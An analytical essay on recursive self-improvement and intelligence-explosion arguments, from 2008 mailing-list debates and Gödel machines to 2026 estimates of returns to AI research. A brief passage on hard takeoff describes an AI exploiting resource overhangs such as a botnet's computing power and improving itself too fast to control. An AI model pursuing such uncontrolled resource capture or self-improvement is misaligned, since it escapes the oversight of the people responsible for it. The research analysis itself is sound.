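In June 2008 Mahoney asked the SL4 list for a working model of recursive self-improvement, in which simulated agents made themselves smarter without outside advice or testing. *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008) listed reasons on both sides. One in favour was that about ten million bits of genetic information produce a brain that can learn a billion bits, so our "code" should be small enough for us to understand. One against was that a program cannot output a program more complex than itself.

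Another member, Peter de Blanc, found a counterexample in a machine that builds a copy of itself with a serial number one higher. Each copy does the same, so the line of machines never ends, but only finitely many machines have a complexity below any given level. Some machine in the line must therefore build one more complex than itself. McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, agreed but thought Kolmogorov complexity was the wrong measure, since a billion PCs take little more information to describe than one PC but can do far more.

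Mahoney posted his own model that September, along with a "rather trivial" program that fitted it. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* summarises the definitions. A goal is a function that gives each possible output a score. A program has that goal if, as it gets more time, its score never falls and always eventually rises again. A program is self-improving if it outputs a better version of itself, which outputs a better one still, and so on without end.

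Mahoney proved that such a program gains very little information. Anyone who has the first version, P₁, can recreate the *n*th by running the first, then running its output, and so on. The only extra information needed is the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down:

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + about log₂ *n*

After a million generations, the program has gained at most about 20 bits. After a billion, it has gained about 30.

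Yampolskiy takes this to mean that self-improving software could gain very little knowledge in practice. That is correct for facts about the outside world, since a sealed-off program cannot find out how a coin landed or at what temperature a new alloy melts. But such a program can still gain skill. For example, a Go program's description after one practice game against itself differs from its description after a million by little more than the number of games. The later version would still beat the earlier one easily, because it has worked out many more consequences of the rules both started with.

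Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* takes this point much further. If the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, then so does the history of the whole universe, including every civilisation in it. The Earth alone has a much higher complexity, because its description must also specify which part of the universe to look at. Adding random bits to a system raises its complexity without making it better at mathematics. A system needs a certain complexity to solve every problem up to a certain level, but adding complexity does not necessarily add ability.

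Mahoney had also argued that an agent that could reliably produce a smarter agent would already be that smart. Yampolskiy gives a formal version, in which a program that can rewrite itself to solve a new problem could already solve it, because the rewriting is part of the solution. Yudkowsky compared such reasoning to claiming that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". Under this reasoning, a system can already do anything it might eventually become able to do, so a child who will learn calculus in ten years already knows it.

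In *A model of RSI*, part of the discussion of the September model, Denis (2008) called self-rewriting an illusion because computers have no firm line between program and data. His example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack from one peg to another. A program that solves it keeps a changing list of moves still to make. Someone who watched only the list might think the program was rewriting itself, although its instructions never change.

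Mahoney accepted that, under his definitions, a self-improving program was no different from an ordinary program that does better with more time. He then suggested that true self-improvement uses only information available at the start. Computer-aided design of faster computers might qualify, but machine learning, education and evolution would not.

That definition keeps the logarithmic limit but excludes nearly everything AI developers do. They train models on enormous amounts of text and learn from experiments, both of which bring in outside information. Denis also pointed out in October that a method for solving every possible problem is hopelessly slow, but the problems that occur are a tiny fraction of those that are mathematically possible, and knowledge about them can greatly shorten the search. Legg's theorem covers every sequence up to a given complexity, so it has little bearing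 on a system that specialises in the problems that occur.

### How to test a smarter successor

A designer who works by experiment must be able to recognise success. Mahoney doubted that a parent program could judge a child more intelligent than itself. In a test of the idea like the one in *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), the programs would face problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as proving a theorem or factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes.

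In one version, a program makes an altered copy of itself, the two play chess, and the loser is deleted. Mahoney saw that the improvement would end once the program played perfectly. Factoring ever larger numbers has no such end point, but nobody had proved that factoring is hard. The only evidence was that many people had failed at it, so a success would show slightly more intelligence than the group that had failed. He also thought that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

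Developers now train models on tasks of this kind, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Mathematicians already had a long list of problems they had failed to solve. OpenAI's models proved one of these, the local smoothing conjecture, and the next day there was a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. People can therefore recognise a result they could not have produced.

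Other abilities are harder to score. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a system that is better at chess with one that is better at poker, since a change that helps in one area may hurt in another. A developer who cares mainly about AI research can give research ability more weight, but still needs a good test of it.

### Loosemore's opaque mechanisms

Richard Loosemore, who had presented a paper at the 2006 Bethesda workshop, gave a different reason to expect that experiments would be necessary. He used "complexity" in the scientific sense, for systems of many interacting parts whose overall behaviour is hard to work out from the parts. A simple example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off. Each square's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its eight neighbours, yet some patterns travel across the grid, which few people would guess from the rules.

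Loosemore thought that any system able to acquire knowledge on its own initiative probably contains some complexity of this kind that nobody can remove. Some of its low-level mechanisms would appear to have nothing to do with intelligence, but the system would not work without them. He blamed AI's slow progress on researchers who thought like mathematicians and tried to derive a design. He wanted them to imitate human thinking at the level of psychology rather than neurons, and to find the right mechanisms by experiment.

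If Loosemore was right, an AI that read its own code could easily misjudge it and remove something essential. This is a problem for seed AI as conceived in 2007, which was supposed to improve itself by understanding its own program. Such an AI might still improve itself, because it could run experiments as well as people could. Loosemore said only that such complexity was probable, and his argument on the AGI list does not show how much of it an intelligent system must have.

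### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine takes the opposite approach and changes nothing until it has proved that the change will help. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts. One part deals with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine expects from the present time *t* until the end of its life at time *T*:

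u = E[r(*t*) + r(*t*+1) + … + r(*T*)]

The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher generates a possible rewrite of the program, along with a series of logical steps.
2. It checks whether those steps prove that switching to the rewrite now gives a higher utility than leaving the program alone.
3. If they do, the machine switches immediately. The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

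Leaving the program alone includes continuing to search for other rewrites. If the machine expects a reward of 1,000 from never changing, 1,500 from a rewrite it has found, and 2,000 from searching a little longer, it does not make that rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore called each change globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources. The machine also cannot swap its utility function for one that promises easy rewards, unless the swap is useful according to its current one.

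The drawback of a Gödel machine is that it must ignore any change it cannot prove to be an improvement. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic always leaves some true statements without a proof. Schmidhuber replied that humans face the same limit. They do when they prove theorems, but engineers constantly adopt changes they have only tested. Legg, who worked at the same Swiss institute, concluded from his second theorem that nobody can discover extremely powerful learning algorithms by mathematics alone. A Gödel machine could still prove more modest improvements, such as a faster way to do the same calculation.

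Even those proofs may take far too long to find. The time needed to search all possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Schmidhuber's searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, which can reach some long proofs sooner, but he left open which theorems a practical version would need from the start. Yampolskiy judged this family of methods "not computationally feasible in practice".

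Schmidhuber also answered the objection that computers were poor at proving theorems, which they no longer are. Finding suitable axioms is a bigger obstacle. To prove that a new training method will make a language model better at research, a machine would need axioms about text, people and laboratories that imply this result, and nobody knows how to write them. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 avoided this problem by testing its changes instead of proving that they would help.

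### Improvement without understanding

Modern training adjusts a model by calculation rather than by proof or random change. For each of the model's billions of numbers, the training program calculates whether a small increase would make the model's errors larger or smaller, adjusts the number accordingly, and then repeats this on more data. The calculation does not show what each number is for. Developers choose the general design and the data, often by trying several versions and keeping the best.

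The resulting system works without anyone fully understanding it. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page of its research on how models work, states that "nobody really knows how they work internally". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how another team working on this problem adopted a more pragmatic approach.

Loosemore was therefore right that it would be hard to trace how a system's mechanism produces its behaviour, at least in the systems people have built so far, but wrong that researchers would have to imitate human thinking to get around this. Mahoney was right that improvement would depend on experiments, although the steps in training are far better directed than those in evolution.

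This weakens several of the obstacles in Yampolskiy's survey. He points out that a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain, and that an AI might lose the ability to analyse itself as it grew more complex. He adds that a system would need all its memory to simulate itself, leaving none for the result. These would be serious problems if a designer had to understand a mind completely before improving on it. But the people who built today's models understood neither their own brains nor the models, and the models now outperform them in some subjects.

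The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has shifted accordingly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, writes that everyone uses the term for feedback from a model's capabilities to improvements in models, though people disagree about how strong the feedback must be. An AI that designs a better training run contributes to this feedback even if it knows no more about its own network than its developers do.

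So premise 4 does not require self-understanding, and people have built machines better than themselves at mathematics, which makes it more plausible that machines can also build machines better than themselves. Some of Yampolskiy's other obstacles remain. Physics limits computation, though that limit is distant. Errors that do not affect test results can pass from one generation to the next and build up until something fails. Experiments also take time and computing power. A designer who understood a network could reject many bad ideas without trying them, but one who does not must train a model to find out whether an idea works.

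## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

A human-level AI could design a better AI without starting an intelligence explosion, because each successor might improve on the last by less, until the gains were too small to notice. Premise 5 rules this out by assuming that each improvement enables enough further improvement to keep the process going. People in 2007 argued about this mostly in words, but their disagreement is easier to understand with a little arithmetic.

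### More than one improvement from each

The explosion school's strong claim, as Yudkowsky put it in September 2007, requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement. He compared such growth to "a chain of nuclear fissions gone critical" and added that it need not follow a smooth curve.

Call the average *m*. One improvement triggers *m* others, these trigger *m*² more, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the total, counting the first improvement, is

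1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *m*)

The total is 10 improvements if *m* is 0.9 and 100 if *m* is 0.99. If *m* is exactly 1, each round brings one new improvement and the process never ends. If *m* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings 117 new improvements.

A technology can therefore help to improve itself without anything dramatic happening. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier, which started a feedback loop in photocopier research that died out almost instantly. A good copier presumably helped engineers share papers and so design a better copier, but the effect was tiny.

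When *m* is above 1, the speed of growth also depends on how long each step takes. In 2013 Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out at once, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same average of 1.0006.

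Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy. But *Why AI may not foom*, a 2012 post, objected that a nuclear reactor is a poor model even as an illustration. A chain reaction can die out, it argued, whereas a mind that runs out of quick insights can fall back on a slower, more exhaustive search.

### A designer whose designs fall behind

An anonymous reader of runamock's Slashdot notice gave the opposing case on 9 September 2007, the second day of the Singularity Summit. As a designer gets smarter, the intelligence of the best machine it can design might rise more slowly than its own. A graph with the designer's intelligence on the horizontal axis and its best design's on the vertical would then have a slope of less than 1.

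Suppose that humans score 100 on some scale, and that

best design = 30 + 0.8 × designer

Suppose humans score 100 on a measure of intelligence and design a machine that scores 110. That machine designs one that scores 118, which designs one that scores 124.4. If each gain continues to be 80 percent of the one before, the total gain can never exceed 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 points. Every machine is smarter than the one that designed it, but none reaches 150. The AI researcher Drew McDermott doubted that growth could continue without limit.

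A reader called vertinox replied that people can become more intelligent than their parents and teachers, and that a machine able to learn could do the same. But the first commenter had not denied that a machine could surpass its designer. If learning added 20 points to every machine, the 30 in the formula would become 50, which would raise the ceiling from 150 to 250 but not remove it.

With a steeper line the outcome is completely different. Suppose that

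best design = 1.2 × designer − 10

The scores now run 100, 110, 122, 136.4, and each gain is 20 percent larger than the last. By the same rule, a designer that scores 50 can only produce its equal, and one that scores 40 produces a machine that scores 38. A score of 50 therefore acts as von Neumann's complexity barrier.

In both examples, humans build a machine that scores 110. Building one AI better than ourselves would therefore support premise 4 but provide almost no evidence about premise 5, which depends on how the gains change over several generations.

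### Generations that get shorter

A different calculation, from an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, was still in circulation in 2007, when Sotala repeated it. Suppose that it takes two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that AIs running on those computers do the work. The first AI needs two years to produce one that is twice as fast. The second also needs two years of its own time, but that is only one year on the calendar. The third needs six months and the fourth three months:

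2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After four years there would have been infinitely many generations. That is physically impossible, but Sotala pointed out that an intelligence explosion requires only minds smarter than ours, not infinitely many generations.

The philosopher David Chalmers called this a "speed explosion" to distinguish it from an intelligence explosion. Each machine in the series is faster than the last but need not be more intelligent. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also noted that Yudkowsky had since marked the essay as obsolete.

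The series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one takes more work than the last, the total changes quickly:

| Work needed, compared with the previous generation | Years for each generation | Years for all generations | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 … | 8 | 7.5 |
| 1.9 times as much | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 … | 40 | 16 |
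| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | No end | 20 |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 … | No end | 227 |

If the work doubles each time, the extra speed exactly cancels the extra difficulty and progress does not accelerate. *Why AI may not foom* reached the same threshold for software with a thought experiment that sorts all possible improvements by how much they offer for the effort and groups them into tiers that each double the software's quality. Growth speeds up if each tier is less than twice as hard as the one before, and slows down if it is more than twice as hard.

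Ten doublings make a machine about a thousand times as fast, and the last column shows that the threshold matters less over that range. If each doubling takes 1.9 times the work of the one before, the series ends after 40 years, while if it takes twice the work, the series never ends. Yet the first ten doublings take 16 years in the first case and 20 in the second.

### Three kinds of growth

Mathematicians would usually describe such a process with an equation for continuous growth:

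d*I*/d*t* = *kI*^*p*

*I* is the level of intelligence and *k* is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent *p* measures how strongly the current level speeds up further improvement. Suppose *I* starts at 1 and at first grows by 10 percent a year.

- If *p* is below 1, intelligence keeps rising, but its percentage growth slows down. With *p* = 0.5, it reaches 2.1 after nine years.
- If *p* is exactly 1, the percentage growth stays constant, which is exponential growth. Intelligence reaches 2.5 after nine years.
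- If *p* is above 1, the percentage growth itself increases, and the equation gives an infinite value at a definite date. With *p* = 2, intelligence reaches 10 after nine years and becomes infinite after ten.

The equation must stop being accurate before the date when its value becomes infinite. That date also depends heavily on *p*. With *p* = 1.1 and the same start, it is a hundred years away.

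None of the three cases has a ceiling, unlike the Slashdot example. People who say that self-improvement would "fizzle" may mean that it would stop or only that it would slow down. A process that slows down could still take machines far beyond humans, given enough time.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers made the assumption behind premise 5 explicit in 2010. His proportionality thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If humans can build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. At 10 percent per step, a hundredfold increase takes 49 steps. Chalmers pointed out that the thesis therefore only has to hold for a limited number of generations.

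He called diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle". In his example, a 10 percent increase leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. All these increases compound to leave the machines only about 21 percent above the starting point.

Chalmers still found the thesis fairly plausible. He thought that a 10 percent increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that raised the next generation's intelligence by more than 10 percent. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Turing's advantage in design ability seemed relatively small, but he helped to invent the computer. Chalmers added that even a limited gain in intelligence would have some of the effects of an explosion if the machines also became much faster.

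He also saw that the answer depends on the scale. If four generations of machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800, each gain is bigger than the last. On a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, the gains are equal. He therefore restricted the argument to scales that match our ordinary sense of what counts as much more intelligent. Changing the scale cannot remove the ceiling in the Slashdot example, because no machine in that series ever becomes as capable as a mind that scores 150 on the original scale.

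Chalmers suggested that the argument needs only some ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and could omit intelligence altogether. Other abilities would then improve only if they were linked to programming, and he regarded the strength of those links as an open question.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013 and called the central issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He described three positions, each with its own evidence.

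In the "intelligence fizzle", better performance takes exponentially more work, as it does for many problems in computer science. An AI that puts in *w* units of work gains only log(*w*), so 1,000 units gain it 3 (in base 10). If it reinvests those 3 units, the result rises to 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing.

In the "intelligence combustion", AI behaves like the world economy, which has reinvested its gains and grown roughly exponentially for decades. No single AI contributes much compared with everyone else. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Robin Hanson, who expected AI to make the economy double in between a month and a year.

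Yudkowsky favoured the third position, the explosion. Evolution did not need exponentially more time for each step from our early ancestors to modern humans, which suggests that better brains did not become much harder to find. Humans have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so economic growth may be a poor guide to what an AI could do.

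*Why AI may not foom* questioned the evidence from evolution. Evolution could improve the brain's size, speed, connections and mental habits all at once, and each improvement may have made the others more valuable. An AI on fixed hardware can change only its software. The paper also roughly estimated that if an AI became as capable as all the world's AI researchers after 80 years of research, and then worked at their pace, it would need more than half a century to double the quality of its software. This assumes there is only one such AI. If its owners could run a hundred copies, as premise 2 suggests, the doubling would take less time.

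### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepted for the sake of argument that machines could approach human intelligence, and disputed only the assumptions about growth. He first argued that the burden of proof is on advocates, because they make an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence: that very fast growth will continue until machines are as far above humans as humans are above mice.

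He is doubtful mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compared research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold.

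He also expected bottlenecks in hardware and elsewhere to slow growth, and physical limits to eventually end it. He argued that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other tasks, exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

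Thorstad then argued that Chalmers's comparison with Turing is weak evidence about later generations, because it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argued that Chalmers confused intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing was but could not have done his work. Both criticisms are sound, so the comparison does little to support the thesis.

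In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom modeled intelligence as growing at a rate equal to design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom also considered a case, corresponding to *p* = 2, in which difficulty falls as intelligence rises and intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. To support the assumption of falling difficulty, he asked readers to suppose that AI's ability had been doubling every 18 months with constant effort, roughly in line with Moore's law and progress in software. Thorstad replied that the effort behind Moore's law had grown enormously, so the difficulty was rising.

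### Why harder ideas do not settle the matter

Diminishing returns alone do not refute premise 5. In Thorstad's pond analogy, the fish get harder to catch while the number of fishermen stays the same. But if AI does the research, each improvement also adds to the research workforce. The outcome then depends on whether that workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

If chips doubled in capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, as Moore's law describes, they went through about 21.5 doublings. Research effort grew eighteenfold over the same period, which is about 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of capacity. If research effort had grown as fast as chip capacity, progress would have accelerated, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

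Chips do not design their own successors, and Thorstad's point about computing power applies here. A thousand times as many transistors do not produce a thousand times as much research. But software can avoid this difficulty in one important case. If a new program does the same work with half the computing power, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, whether or not the program has become more intelligent.

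The gains in chess also look steady partly because of the rating scale. Each gain of a given number of points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds.

Thorstad's objection to extending short-term trends is harder to answer. A well-known model from 1960 fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but population growth slowed long ago. Similarly, evidence that AI research currently has high returns would not show that those returns will last.

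### The returns parameter

Economists now study premise 5 with a model that they first used for ordinary research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give it in this form:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

*A* is the quality of the software, and *E* is the amount of research labour. *λ* measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The hardware stays fixed.

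If AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because better software provides more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same computers. The percentage growth of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). It increases over time if *λ* is greater than *β*, or in other words if

*r* = *λ* / *β* > 1

This returns parameter, *r*, is roughly the number of times the software doubles in quality when research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at a constant rate if it is exactly 1, and slows down if it is below 1. In terms of the earlier growth equation, *p* equals 1 + *λ* − *β*.

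The model therefore already includes Thorstad's worry that ideas get harder to find, as *β*, but not his worry about bottlenecks. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) addresses bottlenecks through a second condition, that AI labour must be able to replace some of the computing power used for experiments.

### What the estimates show

Nobody can measure *r* directly, because AI does not yet do all AI research. Researchers instead compare past growth in software quality with growth in the research workforce. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* presented methods for doing this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* draws on Epoch AI's figures for several kinds of software, in which doubling the research effort generally more than doubled performance. It estimates a roughly even chance that an AI-driven software loop would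 accelerate.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the same question in 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. Davidson then ran a simulation with Thomas Houlden, using a range of values for *r* that started at 0.4. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), they estimated a chance of about 60 percent that progress would accelerate, at least initially, after full automation. One reader complained that their report, with its forty pages and technical methods, did not make clear enough how crude the estimates were. The criticism is fair, because the 60 percent depends on the range they chose for *r*.

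Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warned that such work relied on flawed data and models. Their own central estimates for three areas of AI research were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent ranges were much wider:

- 0.73 to 2.09
- 0.38 to 2.71
- 1.07 to 3.21

Only the last range lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, worked out the implications of these figures by averaging the central estimates. This gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. This pattern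 nearly matches the second row of the table above, where each generation takes 1.5 times as much work as the last.

The value of *λ* looks too high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make discoveries 2.6 times as fast, although some would surely repeat each other's work. The historical data determine the ratio *r* better than they determine *λ* and *β* separately, so a lower *λ* would not necessarily bring *r* below 1. If *λ* were 1 and *r* stayed the same, a tenfold speed-up would take about 12 doublings, or 23 months.

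Chan and colleagues list several other weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting published authors, which can give too high or too low a figure depending on how they define the field. Computing power also grew quickly during the years they studied, and some of the progress they credited to software may have depended on it. That would make *r* too high for a period when hardware was fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make *r* too low.

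Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) adds to the doubt about what the data measure. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better training data, or from a few methods that help mainly when developers use more computing power.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether the AI of 2026, which does only part of the research, already drives an acceleration that needs no extra people or hardware. They estimated the return to research at about 1, because AI software efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year.

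Cunningham and colleagues measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. By their calculation, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, and its engineers estimated that AI now made them four times as productive. That is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold even though the engineers had probably overestimated. Cunningham and colleagues therefore concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it was getting stronger.

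That conclusion depends heavily on how fast software efficiency grows. They list a newer estimate from Epoch AI that it grows tenfold each year. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15 percent to about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent. But if AI had only doubled the engineers' productivity, the gain would be about 4 percent per point, still short of the threshold. Present data cannot settle the question.

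A loop that passes the threshold may later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will improve some parts of its own development much more than others. For example, AI can at most double the efficiency of software that already runs at 50 percent of the best possible efficiency. The parts that improve least also limit the total gain, as they do in a partly automated research project.

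They also separate narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad abilities that matter to the wider economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones, a possibility Chalmers had raised about programming.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) splits *r* into two returns, one for efficiency gains and one for capability gains. Efficiency gains let developers run more AI researchers, while capability gains let AI take over tasks that only humans could do before. In this model, the smaller return determines whether an explosion happens. A million AI researchers would not be enough if they all had to wait for the same few human decisions. Most earlier estimates of *r* cover only one kind of gain, so they may be too optimistic.

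The best current estimates therefore make premise 5 plausible, but the data are also compatible with an *r* below 1. If software now doubles in quality every 4.5 months, nine more doublings would make it about 500 times as good. These would take 17 months with the average values of Chan and colleagues, 40 months with *r* at exactly 1, and about 54 months with *r* at 0.9 (*λ* = 0.9 and *β* = 1). Even in the last case, where Yudkowsky's condition fails and progress slows throughout, software would become about 500 times as good in four and a half years.

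## How fast self-improvement could go, and where it would happen

A loop of self-improvement can sustain itself and still be slow. Premise 6 is that it runs fast. Most stories of a hard takeoff also place the loop in a single project, such as one program rewriting itself in one laboratory. Whether it could stay there depends partly on its speed, because rivals have no time to copy the result if a round of improvement takes an afternoon, but no laboratory can get far alone if each round requires building a new chip factory.

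### Hall's reasons for delay

Vernor Vinge and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had worried that an AI might improve itself too quickly for anyone to control it. Hall believed that unlimited self-improvement was possible but saw little cause for alarm. One reason was that he thought self-improvement would need a whole community of research-level AIs. His other main reasons were practical.

He estimated that only the world's ten or so fastest supercomputers could run a human-level AI. These machines cost millions of dollars and were already in use for other work. Anyone who paid to run an AI full time on IBM's Blue Gene would get roughly one ordinary person's intelligence.

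Expertise also takes time, since people need years to grow up and about another decade to master a field such as AI programming. Hall expected that even engineers with a complete theory of the mind would need years to turn it into software, and that early versions would be incomplete and full of bugs. A finished, highly optimised AI might need 10 to 100 trillion operations a second to match a person, but the first ones would need more.

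The point about expertise has held up worst. Tyler, in *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, replied that machines might mature faster than people and that developers could then clone them. Training a leading model now takes about three months. Hall was closer to the truth about software, since language models went through years of unreliable versions before they could help with research. But Tyler pointed out that enthusiasts might count those years as time before takeoff. Hall's reasons better explain why research-level AI takes a long time to reach than why progress would stay slow afterwards.

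The hardware limit assumes that an AI uses only the computers its owners pay for. According to *AI takeoff*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, Yudkowsky argued that a hard takeoff would be more likely if there were large resource overhangs, which are supplies of some resource that a new AI could start using at once. Bailey reports a possible example from the 2007 Singularity Summit, where James Hughes, the director of a technology ethics institute, described the Storm worm, a malicious program that had infected over 50 million computers and controlled more computing power than 500 supercomputers.

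That is far more than Hall allowed for, but much of it would have been useless for running one mind, because the parts of a large program constantly exchange data and home internet connections were far slower than the links inside a supercomputer. Tyler added that people were already using such networks to send spam and attack companies, so an AI would not be the first to use them.

### A thousandfold speed-up without self-improvement

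Hall's own estimate that ten years of Moore's law would make a human-level AI 1,000 times as fast, at no extra cost, makes his slow takeoff look less reassuring. Multiplying his examples by 1,000 shows how long he assumed a person would take:

| Task | Hall's time for the AI | Implied time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Read an average book with full comprehension | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Take a college course, including homework and research | 10 minutes | 167 hours |
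| Write a book, including research | 2 to 3 hours | 2,000 to 3,000 hours |
| Produce a lifetime's intellectual work | A couple of weeks | About 38 years |

Only the first example is unreasonable. If a person needs six hours to read a book, the AI would need about 20 seconds.

Human chip designers supply the entire gain, so the AI doesn't need to improve itself. Machines could therefore become much faster than people even if premises 4 and 5 were false, as long as the hardware trend continued. Hall thought it would continue. He wrote that people had been predicting the end of Moore's law since the 1970s, so the burden of proof was on them.

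The same trend would also end the shortage of hardware. If ten supercomputers can run ten AIs at human speed, the same money could buy enough hardware to run 10,000 a decade later. This is usually called a soft takeoff because it takes years, but it would end with a very large research workforce.

### The charge of circularity

In 2008 Hall made a sharper objection in *Engineering Utopia*, which he presented at the workshop that followed AGI-08, the first conference on AGI. He argued that many stories of an overnight takeoff are circular, because they are meant to explain how a machine becomes superhuman but start with a machine that already has superhuman abilities. For example, a new AI might rewrite its software, invent better chips and build a factory for them, all within days. No person could do that, so a machine that only matches a person couldn't either.

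Hall thought a young AI would do better to specialise and trade. "You're better off buying chips from Intel than trying to build them yourself," he wrote, in a passage that Tyler quotes. The AI might get better at making chips, but so would Intel. The AI would also have to earn a living, which would leave only a small share of its resources for self-improvement. Tyler replied that a small share of a very large income could still pay for a lot of research. He agreed that the AI would start by trading, but thought it might overtake Intel if regulators stopped the two from working together.

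AI companies have mostly followed Hall's advice. They concentrate on software and buy their chips. Even Google, which designs some of its own chips, relies on other companies to manufacture them.

Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel offered a way to avoid the circularity in their 2011 IEET essay, *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. They start with an AGI that can do AGI research about as well as people can. They accepted that a less capable AGI, such as a general household servant, would bring "just growth as usual", because progress would still depend on how fast and how deeply humans think.

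This answers the logical objection, since the AI researcher only has to be human-level, but it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion could happen overnight. In his book *Beyond AI*, Hall argued that the first AI computer scientist would "simply add one more scientist to the existing field". Tyler again answered that the AI could be cloned, but the number of clones depends on the available hardware. In 2007, with ten suitable supercomputers in the world, cloning would have made little difference.

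### Companies that already improve themselves

*When Machines Improve Machines* quotes an argument that self-improving superintelligences already exist and that Intel is one of them. Intel's engineers use computers to design chips. Better chips make those computers more powerful, so they can run more detailed simulations and take over more of the design work. Yet Intel has not undergone an intelligence explosion, and Google's percentage growth has slowed as the company has got bigger.

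Tyler made a similar argument and asked when a takeoff should be considered to have started. If Google eventually built the decisive AI, the takeoff could be said to have begun with the company's early work in 1996. He expected machines to replace people in such companies gradually, with no sudden jump when the last person was replaced.

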